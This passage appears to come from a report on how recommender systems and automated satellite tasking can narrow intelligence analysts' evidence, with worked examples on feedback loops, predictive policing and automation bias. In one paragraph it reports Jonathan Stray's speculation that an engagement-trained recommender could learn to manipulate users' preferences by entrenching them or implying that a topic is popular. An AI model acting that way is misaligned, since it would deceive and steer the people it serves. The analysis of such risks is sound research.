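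A computer can't compare reports until it has turned them into numbers. One way is to build a large table A, with a row for each document and a column for each word, and then look for two much smaller tables W and H such that

A ≈ W × H

W records how much of each topic a document contains, and H records how strongly each word belongs to each topic. Gadepally and colleagues applied this method to Twitter posts and asked for five topics. One was about dating, another was about a guitar competition in Atlanta, and the other three were posts with Turkish, Spanish and English words. A topic here is a set of words that tend to occur together, and it may not be a subject in the ordinary sense. Newer systems use a neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share no words.

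The system can build a profile of the analyst in the same form, from the reports that person has opened or rated highly. It then measures how closely a new report matches the profile. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For lists without negative numbers, the result ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mixture).

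Suppose the analyst's profile scores 4 for exercises, 3 for railways and 0 for medicine. A new ministry statement about troops travelling to an exercise by rail might have the same three scores, giving it a similarity of 1. A report of blood stocks moving by rail might score 0, 3 and 4. Its similarity is 9/25, or 0.36, so the system ranks it much lower than the statement, although it is more diagnostic.

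This kind of matching narrows the range of subjects an analyst sees more than the range of conclusions. A report headed "Exercise is cover for attack" would score well with this analyst because it is about exercises. The analyst would miss evidence for one hypothesis only when that evidence also tends to cover unfamiliar subjects, as the blood report does.

The system can also rank documents using colleagues' behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering. In the Lincoln Laboratory example, five analysts have rated documents on cyber attacks from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful), and the system must decide whether to show document 5 or document 6 to Analyst 1.

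| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Doc 6 | Similarity to Analyst 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ? | ? | – |
| Analyst 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Analyst 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Analyst 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Analyst 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.79 |

The similarity column is again a cosine, but calculated after subtracting each person's average rating, because some people rate more generously than others. It can therefore be negative. The system keeps only colleagues with a similarity of at least 0.5, which leaves Analysts 2 and 4. They rated document 5 above their averages, by 0.83 and 0.67. The average of these, weighted by similarity, is 0.76, and adding Analyst 1's average of 4 gives a predicted rating of 4.76. Both rated document 6 below their averages, and the same calculation gives 2.76. (The published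 figure is 2.97, which seems to be an error.) The system therefore recommends document 5.

Analyst 3's top mark for document 6 had no effect on the result because Analyst 3's earlier ratings did not resemble Analyst 1's. With this method, a shared opinion can affect the ranking directly. Two analysts may rate documents alike because they cover the same railway network or because they both think State A is holding an exercise, and the ratings alone do not show which reason applies.

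Designers can then add their own rules. A shop might favour products with a high profit margin, and an agency might favour anything that bears on the minister's question. Finally, the system returns the top item, a fixed number of items, or everything above a threshold, records what the analyst does next, and starts again. Gadepally and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering orders information without deleting any. Low-ranked reports do stay in the database, but a busy analyst won't get far enough down the list to read them.

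### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

A fixed number of items is easy for the reader to manage, but twelve a day is too many in a quiet week and perhaps far too few on the day before an invasion. A threshold lets the number vary, but it has a different problem when important reports are rare.

Suppose 20 of 100,000 incoming reports matter, and a detector finds 95% of those 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The analyst receives 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 matters. Checking them all at a minute each would take about 17 hours. The obvious response is to raise the threshold for sending an alert. The lower two rows of this table use invented but plausible error rates.

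| Threshold | Share of important reports found | Share of others wrongly flagged | True alerts | Important reports missed | False alerts | Alerts that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 19 | 1 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 60% | 0.1% | 12 | 8 | about 100 | 11% |
| High | 30% | 0.01% | 6 | 14 | about 10 | 38% |

The high threshold would feel much better to use because its alerts are often right and the analyst never sees the 14 reports it missed. Those 14 are the ones among the 20 that looked least like past important reports, perhaps because they were short, hedged, or about something new. A report that a clinic near the border has cancelled its surgeons' leave might be one of them.

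Scoring reports one at a time makes this worse. If the cancelled leave and a local shortage of diesel are independent signs and each is three times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, the two together multiply the odds of an attack by nine. But each report may score below the threshold on its own, in which case the analyst sees neither and can't combine them.

Lincoln Laboratory's own results show how much a filter's results depend on how rare the relevant items are. Its CHARIOT program looked for discussions of cyber attacks in social media. When 1% of the incoming posts were relevant, 78% of the posts it passed were relevant, compared with 43% for a simple keyword filter. In the State A example, only 0.02% of the reports matter. With the same error rates, about 7% of what CHARIOT passed would be relevant. Deciding whether a report matters is presumably also harder than deciding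 whether a post is about cyber attacks. And the 78% doesn't measure how many relevant posts the filter stopped.

Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one finds seven more important reports but adds about 900 false alerts, or about 129 for each extra report. If missing a sign of invasion is more than 129 times as bad as checking a false alert, the low threshold seems right. But this assumes that the analyst examines the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. Gadepally and colleagues mention that the American retailer Target ignored its security software's warning of a real network breach, along with many false warnings.

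### Summaries and interruptions

Once the system has chosen a report, a language model can shorten it. *SummShaper*, by Harrison, Evans and colleagues, describes how their group did this at the lab's 2024 conference. The program divided each document into chunks and numbered the sentences, and the model had to cite the relevant numbers with each statement in its summary. An analyst could click a number to see the original sentence.

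To test this, the researchers gave five analysts five summaries, three of which contained two planted falsehoods each. One falsehood was that the summer conference would build an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90% accuracy. The analysts noticed the falsehoods in many instances, but the report gives no detection rate, and a rate from five people would not have meant much. One participant was not confident that the summary had captured the key points and felt they were "missing a lot of information". The links help with the first complaint because they let a reader check what is in the summary, but a sentence that the model left out has no link.

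*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts. Editors removed less than 2.5% of the drafts' text, which suggests that most of it was acceptable. As with the previous result, though, this figure doesn't measure what the drafts lacked.

The remaining decision is when to deliver the notice. MITRE's *Breaking News* (2022) gives two reasons for speed: modern warfare leaves commanders less time to decide, and better collection gives analysts more raw material to get through before they can warn anyone. But an immediate alert also interrupts whatever the analyst is doing.

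Experiments outside intelligence work suggest that even short interruptions can be harmful. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary interruptions can derail the train of thought*, had students do a computer task with steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people interrupted while answering office emails finished sooner, with no measurable loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure.

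Weighing conflicting evidence about State A is probably more like keeping one's place in a sequence than like answering email, though it isn't very similar to either. The analyst may also need minutes rather than seconds to deal with an alert. It seems sensible to interrupt the analyst only for reports that lose value by the hour, such as news that the brigades have received live ammunition. One reason to have a daily morning report is that less urgent items, such as a study of State A's railway budget, can wait for it.

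Security rules also limit how a system can deliver notices. Students designing a daily report for the lab proposed a smartwatch that would show an analyst new developments during a coffee break. Girona and colleagues report that the analysts who reviewed the proposal objected because such devices break the rules in highly sensitive workplaces.

### What the system learns from the reader

To rank items for one person, a recommender needs some sign of what that person values. The sign may be an explicit rating, such as a score out of five, or an engagement signal, meaning behaviour such as opening, reading or saving an item. Commercial services rely heavily on engagement because people seldom rate items. Netflix, for instance, moved from star ratings towards clicks and viewing time.

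Engagement signals carry information that an agency would lose by ignoring them. Lincoln Laboratory's Delve recommended documents to analysts working on broad questions, who often don't know what to search for. It combined features of each document with collective browsing behaviour, such as which articles people tended to open one after another. Delve did significantly better than methods that used only page attributes or word frequencies.

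However, people open reports for many reasons. The State A analyst may open one because it is important, because its title is alarming, because it supports the draft due at noon, or to refute it. A system that counts clicks treats these as the same. It also counts nothing when the analyst learns everything from the title alone, although the report may have been very useful.

Jonathan Stray's argument in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, which the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences helped fund, starts from this difference between engagement and value. What an analyst believes affects what the analyst opens. The system learns from the opened items and shows more like them. Those items affect what the analyst believes, and the cycle begins again. This is a feedback loop, and nobody in it needs to behave badly. The analyst reads what looks relevant and the system supplies what the analyst reads.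 (Stray also describes a slower loop through collection.)

The cycle can be short, as in Dynamic Customization of Content Filtering, a Lincoln Laboratory tool. An analyst begins with keywords, a place and a time period, then marks some of the results as relevant or irrelevant. The program builds a second filter from those marks and rebuilds it whenever the analyst adds more. This works well for removing football results from a search for troop movements. But if an analyst who expects a military exercise starts marking rumours of war as irrelevant, the program will filter those out too.

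Stray also expects more capable systems to influence their users actively. A recommender trained to increase engagement over months could learn that some sequences of items change people in ways that raise engagement. It might entrench someone's preferences by showing content that person strongly dislikes, or suggest that everyone else is following a topic. This is possible in principle, and more worrying in systems that plan further ahead. The danger seems less pressing for a system that serves a few hundred analysts, though such a system can still cause trouble simply by following clicks. It would have little data from which to learn these strategies unless developers had first trained it elsewhere.

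### Position, popularity and personal narrowing

Some of the distortion comes from position bias, which doesn't depend on what analysts believe. People click more on items near the top of a list, even when lower items are just as relevant. Suppose two reports about State A's railways are equally useful, but analysts open the one listed first three times as often. Of 40 clicks, it will get 30 and the other will get 10. A system that uses clicks to measure usefulness will rate the first report three times as high and keep it on top.

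In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed how far such accidents can go. They let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They split some of the participants into eight separate groups, each starting with no downloads, and showed them how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but early luck largely determined how the rest did.

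Popularity bias arises when a system favours whatever a large group is likely to click. Popular reports are often good, but this bias serves people with unusual needs badly. If most of the State A desk works on armour, the one medical specialist may never see the blood report. The whole desk may also read the same railway report, in which case agreement among its analysts would be weak evidence that they are right.

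Gadepally and colleagues suggested guiding novices along the search paths of experienced analysts. Novices would gain the veterans' knowledge but would also miss the places the veterans never look. The researchers also warned that a user who worked out how the system behaves might be able to make a particular item appear on a colleague's screen by submitting certain inputs.

Unlike popularity bias, personal narrowing adapts to one reader, and the two can counteract each other. If only one analyst on a desk expects an exercise, a purely personal ranking would show that analyst more and more evidence of an exercise. A popularity ranking would keep showing the analyst what the rest of the desk finds important, including the evidence for an attack. If the desk is wrong and the lone analyst is right, the popularity ranking does more harm.

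Stray thinks engineers can largely correct position and popularity bias with methods from other fields, because they can define an objective baseline. For example, they can estimate how often people would have clicked on a report if it had appeared elsewhere in the list. Personal narrowing has no such baseline, because no one can say how much evidence for an attack a particular analyst should have seen without already having a view about what the evidence as a whole shows.

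### Five rounds of clicking

A small calculation shows how a mild preference can build up. Call an item congenial if it supports the analyst's current view. Suppose the first feed is half congenial, the analyst opens 60% of congenial items and 40% of the others, and the system makes the next feed match the mixture of items opened. If p is the congenial share of one feed, the share in the next is

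0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

In terms of odds this is simpler: each round multiplies the odds that an item is congenial by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| Feed | Odds, congenial to other | Congenial share |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After 1 round | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| After 2 rounds | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| After 3 rounds | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| After 4 rounds | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| After 5 rounds | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |

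The analyst's habits do not change during this calculation. In the last round, the analyst still opens 40% of the contrary items shown and could honestly claim to read both sides, but the system now shows very few contrary items. If reading confirming items also made the analyst more partial to them, the narrowing would be faster.

Even a much weaker preference can narrow the feed if there are enough rounds. An analyst who opens 52% of congenial items and 48% of others would have a feed about 60% congenial after five rounds. With a new feed every working day, it would be 92% congenial after six weeks. An analyst who conscientiously opens more of the contrary items would end up with a mostly contrary feed, which is no fairer a sample.

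The calculation is deliberately extreme in that the next feed depends only on the last round of clicks. If half of every feed instead came from an even supply unaffected by clicks, and only the other half followed them, the original 60% and 40% would raise the congenial share to about 59%, where it would stay. So the size of the effect depends less on the analyst's bias than on how closely the feed follows it, which the designers control.

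### Simulations and real platforms

Published simulations replace this arithmetic with more realistic users and algorithms. Stray relies on several, including two that examine different dangers. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a person whose interest in an item changes each time the system shows it. They separated the effect of the system showing less variety from the effect of exposure strengthening the person's own interests. Interests tended to become extreme. The best protection was for the system to keep making some random choices while the supply of new items kept growing, and intelligence agencies have plenty of new items.

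In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) had several recommendation algorithms suggest films to simulated users, added the users' responses to the data, and repeated the process. The algorithms recommended popular films more and more, the variety of recommended films shrank, and users' profiles drifted away from their original tastes and towards one another. The effect was generally stronger for users in a minority group. On the State A desk, this effect would make analysts increasingly alike, whereas in the model of Jiang and colleagues each would move to a personal extreme.

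Evidence from real platforms was scarce when Stray wrote in 2023, partly because outside researchers could not run the relevant experiments. Several teams have since published experiments or found ways around the problem, and some of the results do not support the theory.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested narrowing most directly, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They trained programs on the viewing histories of real YouTube users. Some programs then kept copying what the real user watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan video. The users' own choices were apparently narrower than the recommender's, perhaps because a recommender tends to steer people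 with unusual tastes towards what is popular.

Other experiments tested how narrow feeds affect opinion. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. About half of what a typical user saw came from like-minded sources. The researchers cut this material by about a third for some 23,000 users and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on opinions about policy, though the exposure was short.

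In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect. For seven weeks in 2023, they assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine, but those who switched it off did not move back. They had begun following conservative activists while using the algorithm and kept following them afterwards. The same could happen at an agency if an analyst saved searches for recommended topics, because replacing the recommender would not remove those searches.

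Together, these studies suggest that strong, automatic narrowing is unlikely on large consumer platforms. They are less reassuring about beliefs than they first appear. Most adults have held their political opinions for years and have many reasons for them, so a few weeks of different posts may well make no difference. The State A analyst's opinion about the brigades is perhaps two weeks old and rests almost entirely on the reports in the feed. In this respect the analyst is more like the students who guessed the colours in an urn from a filtered sample, many of whom guessed wrong.

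### Whether analysts differ from consumers

US intelligence standards direct analysts to consider contrary information and alternative explanations, a duty that people scrolling through videos don't have. Colleagues and editors challenge analysts' drafts, and a cable from an embassy may reach them regardless of how the recommender ranks it. *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (National Academies, 2019) describes people who perform many tasks and play many roles, so they are unlikely to depend on one feed for everything. Some subjects also generate few reports. If only 40 new reports a day concern State A's army, one analyst can read them all, and the ranking affects little more than the reading order.

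Other differences make the problem worse. Gadepally and colleagues compared commercial and defence uses in 2016, and several of their contrasts bear on narrowing:

- A shop knows whether a customer bought the product. An agency may not learn for months whether a report was important, if it ever does, so clicks are tempting as a substitute.
- Commercial systems learn from millions or billions of users, and defence systems may have hundreds or thousands. A few colleagues' habits can therefore have a large effect on everyone's ranking.
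- The past is a reasonable guide to what shoppers will want, but a poor guide to what an opponent will do. Nine exercises on the border would teach a system which reports mattered during exercises.
- Companies adjust their systems continually, while defence systems go long periods between improvements, so a bad loop could run for longer before anyone fixed it.

Expertise doesn't clearly help. Expert users may notice a strange ranking sooner, and Gadepally and colleagues expected them to demand reasons for recommendations. But experts also have firmer views for a system to learn, and they often work in a hurry. Girona and colleagues cite earlier research on analysts' working culture, which found that pressure for quick results leaves less opportunity to consider different possibilities and encourages confirmation bias. An analyst with ten minutes rather than an hour will probably read the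 top of the list instead of looking for contrary reports.

Analysts' other sources are the best reason to expect less narrowing than the 88% in the simple calculation. Required reading works like the half of the feed that ignored clicks, which held the congenial share to 59%. But it has this effect only if somebody chooses it independently of what analysts have been opening. If a desk fills its required list with last week's most-read reports, it is ranking by popularity again.

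## Automated tasking: when the system also steers what is collected

Required reading can offset a recommender that has narrowed what analysts see, but it can only include material that someone has collected. Automated tasking gives software some influence over what is collected.

### How much of the choice software makes

In the United States, the CIA manages collection from human sources, the National Security Agency manages intercepts, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages satellite pictures. In *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) describe these as separate silos. They think the government's official list of intelligence priorities has only a marginal effect on routine tasking.

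Software can automate tasking to different degrees. In the least automated form, it suggests requests. After several reports of medical supplies moving by rail, a program might draft a request for pictures of likely hospital sites, which the analyst covering State A then sends or deletes. In "tip and cue", one sensor's detection directs another sensor. When an intercept station picks up a new radio network near the border, the program points a satellite camera there on the next pass, perhaps before any analyst has heard of the network. In the most automated form, software chooses targets for a whole set of sensors. When someone asks whether State A has moved ammunition forward, the software decides which satellites observe which places, and when.

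An analyst can reject a bad suggestion but can't easily notice a good one the program never made. With hundreds of sensors, nobody could review every choice anyway.

### What the public record confirms

Most of the public evidence comes from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites. Its best-known project in this area is Sentient, which talking points dated September 2016 described as a research and development programme "allowing automated tasking and collection" (NRO, 2016). The software would interpret incoming data, identify what further data were needed, and arrange collection to fill the gaps. Analysts would be involved throughout, but tasking, collection and processing would run "at machine speed". NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) adds tip and cue to the plan, and lists automatic tasking among the capabilities the programme aimed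 to demonstrate.

These documents confirm what the NRO was trying to build, but not that Sentient has ever directed satellites in normal operations. The NRO blacked out parts of both documents before releasing them. The journalist Sarah Scoles, whom The Black Vault quotes, wrote cautiously in 2019 that Sentient "is (or at least aims to be)" a tool that anticipates events and points satellites at the interesting ones.

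The NRO has put more than 200 satellites into orbit in the last several years. Operators used to command each satellite individually, but NRO (2026) expects the growth to exceed what human operators can effectively manage. According to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 and counting satellites* (2025), NRO director Chris Scolese wants users to be able to ask in plain English how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. AI would then pick the sensors, angles and times, and combine the results into one report.

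That was a goal in September 2025. By May 2026, Scolese was saying that the NRO uses AI to simplify tasking and to plan across the satellite constellation. He did not say which choices still need a person's approval.

Scolese also called it "relatively easy" to verify that AI is tasking satellites correctly, because tests can double-check the outcome, and harder to verify AI's analysis of what the sensors record (Breaking Defense's *AI explainability is a major concern for National Reconnaissance Office director* (2026)). Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) reports that the agency has built a computing environment for such tests. It does seem easy to check whether a satellite photographed the right railway yard from the right angle. It is much harder to check whether the analyst would have learned more from another target,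 because there is no picture of that target to compare.

### Unread and uncollected evidence

Stray's first feedback loop, in which clicks shape the ranking, affects only which existing reports an analyst reads. The second loop affects what agencies collect, because they can't collect everything and choose partly based on what analysts have already concluded. The new material then shapes the next conclusion.

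The State A analyst expects an exercise and asks for pictures of the training ranges. The pictures show tanks practising, and the analyst adds them to the file on the exercise. Everything in the file is true. But tanks might well practise before an attack too, and the satellite used its pass to photograph the ranges instead of the hospital sites.

Stray's *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* describes this loop as slower than the first but perhaps more consequential. It is slow because people have to form a view, write a request and wait. A system like the one the NRO planned, where the software's own interpretation leads directly to new collection, would remove much of the delay.

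An analyst or auditor can correct the first loop by sampling the low-ranked reports, but they cannot sample material that was never collected. Weinbaum and colleagues write that if the needle is in the half of the haystack that nobody collected, sifting through the other half will not find it. The agency can sometimes collect the material later. A field hospital may stand for weeks, so a late picture is nearly as good as an early one, but a telephone call that nobody recorded is usually lost.

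Another danger is treating "we have no picture of a hospital" as "there is no hospital". In the earlier example, State A would set up field hospitals before 90% of attacks and for 30% of exercises, so a search that found none divided the odds of an attack by 7. That assumed a complete search. Suppose the satellite covers only half of the likely sites, and a hospital is equally likely to be at any of them. The chance of seeing no hospital is then 10% + 45% = 55% before an attack, and 70% + 15% = 85% during an exercise.

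| What the satellite covered | Chance of no sighting before an attack | Chance of no sighting during an exercise | Effect on the odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every likely site | 10% | 70% | Divide by 7 |
| Half of the sites | 55% | 85% | Divide by about 1.5 |
| None of the sites | 100% | 100% | No change |

The analyst's file looks the same in all three cases because it contains no hospital. To know which row applies, the analyst needs a record of which places the satellite photographed as well as what the images showed.

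Stray suggests that Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, which tries to disprove hypotheses, could guide collection. Heuer also warned against dropping a hypothesis merely because nobody has proved it, since people then stop looking for evidence for it. Following this sensible advice would mean pointing the satellite at the hospital sites. But the experiment with law students suggests that teaching people the method may not change what they ask for.

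### Iraq before 2003

People can produce this loop without any software. Stray borrows the comparison of intelligence work to searching under rocks from Paul Pillar, who was the US national intelligence officer responsible for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, and applies it to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Pillar's own main example of misdirected attention was the alleged alliance between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda. In passages quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), he writes that this subject received "enormous attention" because the administration wanted to connect an invasion of Iraq with the war on terror, not because intelligence officials had judged that such an alliance existed or was likely.

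Pillar explained how this worked in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. Official inquiries had asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them, and the analysts said no. Pillar thought this was the wrong question, because repeatedly asking agencies about one angle can redirect their resources without any direct pressure.

Pillar did not think this explained everything. He suspected that without the political pressure, the agencies' judgements on weapons would have differed in wording and emphasis, but not fundamentally. The mistaken view was widely shared, and collection had been insufficient.

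Thomas Joscelyn disputed the account of al-Qaeda in *Rogue Bureaucrat* (Washington Examiner, 2006). Citing a Senate committee's report, he pointed out that the CIA wrote a September 2002 paper on Iraq and terrorism without a specific request, because its officials thought new intelligence justified another look. The same report found that the CIA had no focused plan for recruiting human sources on Iraq's terrorist links until 2002, and depended entirely on foreign governments for information about Iraq and al-Qaeda.

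One unrequested paper doesn't show that repeated questions had no effect on the agencies' priorities. But Joscelyn's second point is good, because more attention to a neglected subject may correct a bias rather than create one. Pillar was also defending his colleagues' work, and neither side measured how much collection changed. Pillar's account describes the mechanism credibly but is weak evidence of how large the effect was.

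During 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite imagery collection on Iraq's suspected weapons programmes, and in March 2002 it began photographing many more places. Analysts then began seeing more of the distinctive tanker trucks they associated with chemical weapons, and took this as a sign that Iraq had resumed production. Some of them did not know that collection had changed. Iraq turned out to have no stockpile of chemical weapons, and at least part of the increase may have come from taking more pictures of places where the trucks already were. At one important barracks there was no way to tell whether truck activity had increased, because the satellites had not regularly photographed it before.

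### Two equally busy areas

Police forces have a similar problem when they use software to decide where to patrol. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and the software sends them toward areas with more recorded crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the simplest case, with one officer and two areas.

Imagine an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning the software draws a ball at random and puts it back. An officer spends the day in the area that matches the ball's colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour. Nobody records anything in the area the officer did not visit.

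Suppose a visit to either area has the same chance of finding a crime, so the fair result would be an even split of visits. Each discovery in one area makes the next visit there more likely, so a few lucky early discoveries lead to more visits and more discoveries there. In the long run, the share of visits to area A settles at a value that depends on chance. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, that value follows a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

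With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. One time in five, one of the areas will end up with more than 90% of the visits. With two red balls and one black, area A will get two thirds of the visits on average and will finish ahead three times out of four. The same imbalance is harder to reverse when the history is longer. If the urn starts with 20 red balls and 10 black, area A will finish ahead about 97% of the time. The crime rates affect how fast the process runs but don't change any of these figures.

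In the model, if the rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate. This happens even when a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, so that the two areas deserve almost equal attention.

Complete lock-in can take a very long time, however. Ignoring chance and starting with one ball of each colour, the urn would need about 35 billion balls to reach a split of nine to one in favour of area B at these rates. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would need about 90. Complete lock-in is therefore a realistic worry when one place really is much busier than the other. When the two are similar, the bigger problem is that early luck and old records determine the split. Discarding old records would speed up lock-in, because the urn would hold fewer balls.

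Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations using historical crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most past incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the police sent to the two, but the urn model sent it 100%. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities were using. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

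### Correcting for where someone looked

The researchers propose discarding more of the records from the places that officers visit most. If the software sends the officer to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, it should drop 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. Alternatively, it can keep every record and divide each area's count by the probability that the officer was sent there, a method that survey statisticians have used since the 1950s.

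The same arithmetic applies to State A. Suppose a satellite can photograph either the northern or the southern part of the border each day, and each picture has a 10% chance of showing military activity.

| Over 1,000 days | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the satellite looked | 900 | 100 |
| Days on which it found activity | 90 | 10 |
| Records left after dropping 90% in the north and 10% in the south | 9 | 9 |
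| Or: records divided by the chance of having looked | 100 | 100 |

In the raw records, the north looks nine times as active, but either correction shows that the two areas are equally active. In the simulations, the urn appeared to converge to the right shares once the researchers applied the correction. PredPol's allocations still fluctuated, but around the right level. The researchers changed only the data going into PredPol, so an agency could in principle do the same with a product whose workings it can't inspect.

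The correction removes the bias, but the southern estimate still rests on only 100 pictures, so chance could easily move the corrected figure from 100 to 70 or 130. If the satellite never looks south, the correction would have to divide by a probability of zero. The method therefore works only if the satellite has some chance of looking at every place.

### How far the policing model applies to intelligence

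Police also hear about crimes from residents, whether or not an officer is nearby. An informant in the south or a cable from an embassy could do the same for the State A desk. Ensign and colleagues found that such independent reports reduce the runaway effect but don't remove it. With the Oakland rates and equal weight for crimes found by police and crimes reported by residents, their formula gives the busiest area about 60% of the police instead of the correct 57%, a far smaller error than sending all of them there. This result assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rates. PredPol did worse, remaining susceptible to the runaway effect even with many such reports.

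Several sensors may also cover one place, and at present different agencies usually direct them. Weinbaum and colleagues want the agencies to unify tasking and the later steps so that they duplicate less work and share more of what they collect. The case for this is strong, but having separate managers with separate habits also provides crude protection against everyone looking at the same things. A single planning system would remove that protection unless its designers replaced it.

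Satellite operators have another advantage over the officer in the model. They know where and when they took every picture, including the ones that showed nothing, so they have the figures needed for the correction. An agency knows much less precisely where its human sources "looked".

In the model, the true crime rate stays the same wherever the officer goes, but State A can respond to where the satellites look, which makes the problem worse. It can watch for patterns in their coverage and move ammunition where they seldom look. It could also park decoy tanks in the north. If the system learns from detections, each decoy it finds there shifts more passes from the south to the north.

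Camouflage also defeats the correction. Suppose State A hides its southern forces so well that a picture has only a 2% chance of revealing them, instead of 10%. The 100 southern pictures would show activity about twice, and dividing by the chance of having looked would give 20, against 100 in the north. The system would estimate that the south is one-fifth as active as the north. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and concede that their remedy might fail without this assumption.

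An intelligence service also has a different aim from the one in the police model, where the ideal is to give each place attention in proportion to its activity. An analyst wants the information that best distinguishes an attack from an exercise. A picture of a quiet hospital site could help with that much more than a tenth picture of tanks at a busy yard, whether or not it shows anything. Even a perfectly corrected count of activity would therefore be an incomplete guide to where to look.

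### How automated tasking could widen coverage

Collection is already uneven without automated tasking, because the analyst's requests and the minister's questions narrow it, as the Iraqi case suggests. After nine exercises on the same border, State A specialists probably have favourite yards and radio frequencies. Software could check the others every week, a task people may find tedious.

The plans for Sentient include cataloguing normal patterns and detecting departures from them. Under this rule, an unusually full car park at a provincial clinic might prompt a second look even if no analyst had thought about clinics. The rule selects what differs from the past, whether or not it agrees with what the analyst believes. It also requires pictures of ordinary places on ordinary days, which analysts lacked for the Iraqi barracks. Its weakness is that it may not flag brigades at the border,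 because State A has sent them there so often that they look normal.

More satellites also help, because an agency that can photograph both the ranges and the hospitals no longer has to choose between them. Some evidence that would not have been collected is instead stored unread, where someone can still find it later. This moves the bottleneck from collection to processing, and Weinbaum and colleagues note that the National Security Agency already processes only a fraction of the communications it collects.

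Whether a planning system widens or narrows coverage depends largely on what it maximises. If it maximises detections per picture, it will keep returning to a busy railway yard. If it is rewarded for reducing uncertainty, or must reserve some capacity for places it ranks low, it will sometimes photograph an empty field. The NRO's public statements mention speed, accuracy and filling gaps in knowledge, but not how the software identifies those gaps.

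## Automation bias: whether analysts check what the machine gives them

Ranking and tasking systems limit the evidence an analyst has, but they don't force a conclusion. The analyst covering State A can still search the database, call a colleague or ask for another picture. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people make such checks when a machine has already given them an answer. They call one kind of failure to check automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's output, or misses what it fails to flag, when other available information should have prompted a check.

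### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person may follow a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates these errors with accidents involving cars, aircraft and missile systems.

Suppose the State A analyst reads in the morning notice that two brigades are loading their tanks for the journey home. The program has misclassified a picture of soldiers unloading tanks. In an intercept from the same night, the brigades ask for more tents, but the analyst makes an error of commission by putting the departure in the draft without opening the intercept. On another morning, the notice contains nothing medical. The analyst has read in a local newspaper that a clinic near the border is turning patients away, but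 assumes the system would have flagged anything important about hospitals. The analyst therefore makes an error of omission, leaving the report about blood stocks unread in the database.

With tailored notices, omissions are more dangerous than wrong alerts. An analyst or editor who sees a wrong alert may notice that it conflicts with something else, but neither can check the blood report if the system leaves it out. A high alert threshold makes omissions more likely. At the highest threshold in the earlier example, the system missed 14 of 20 important reports.

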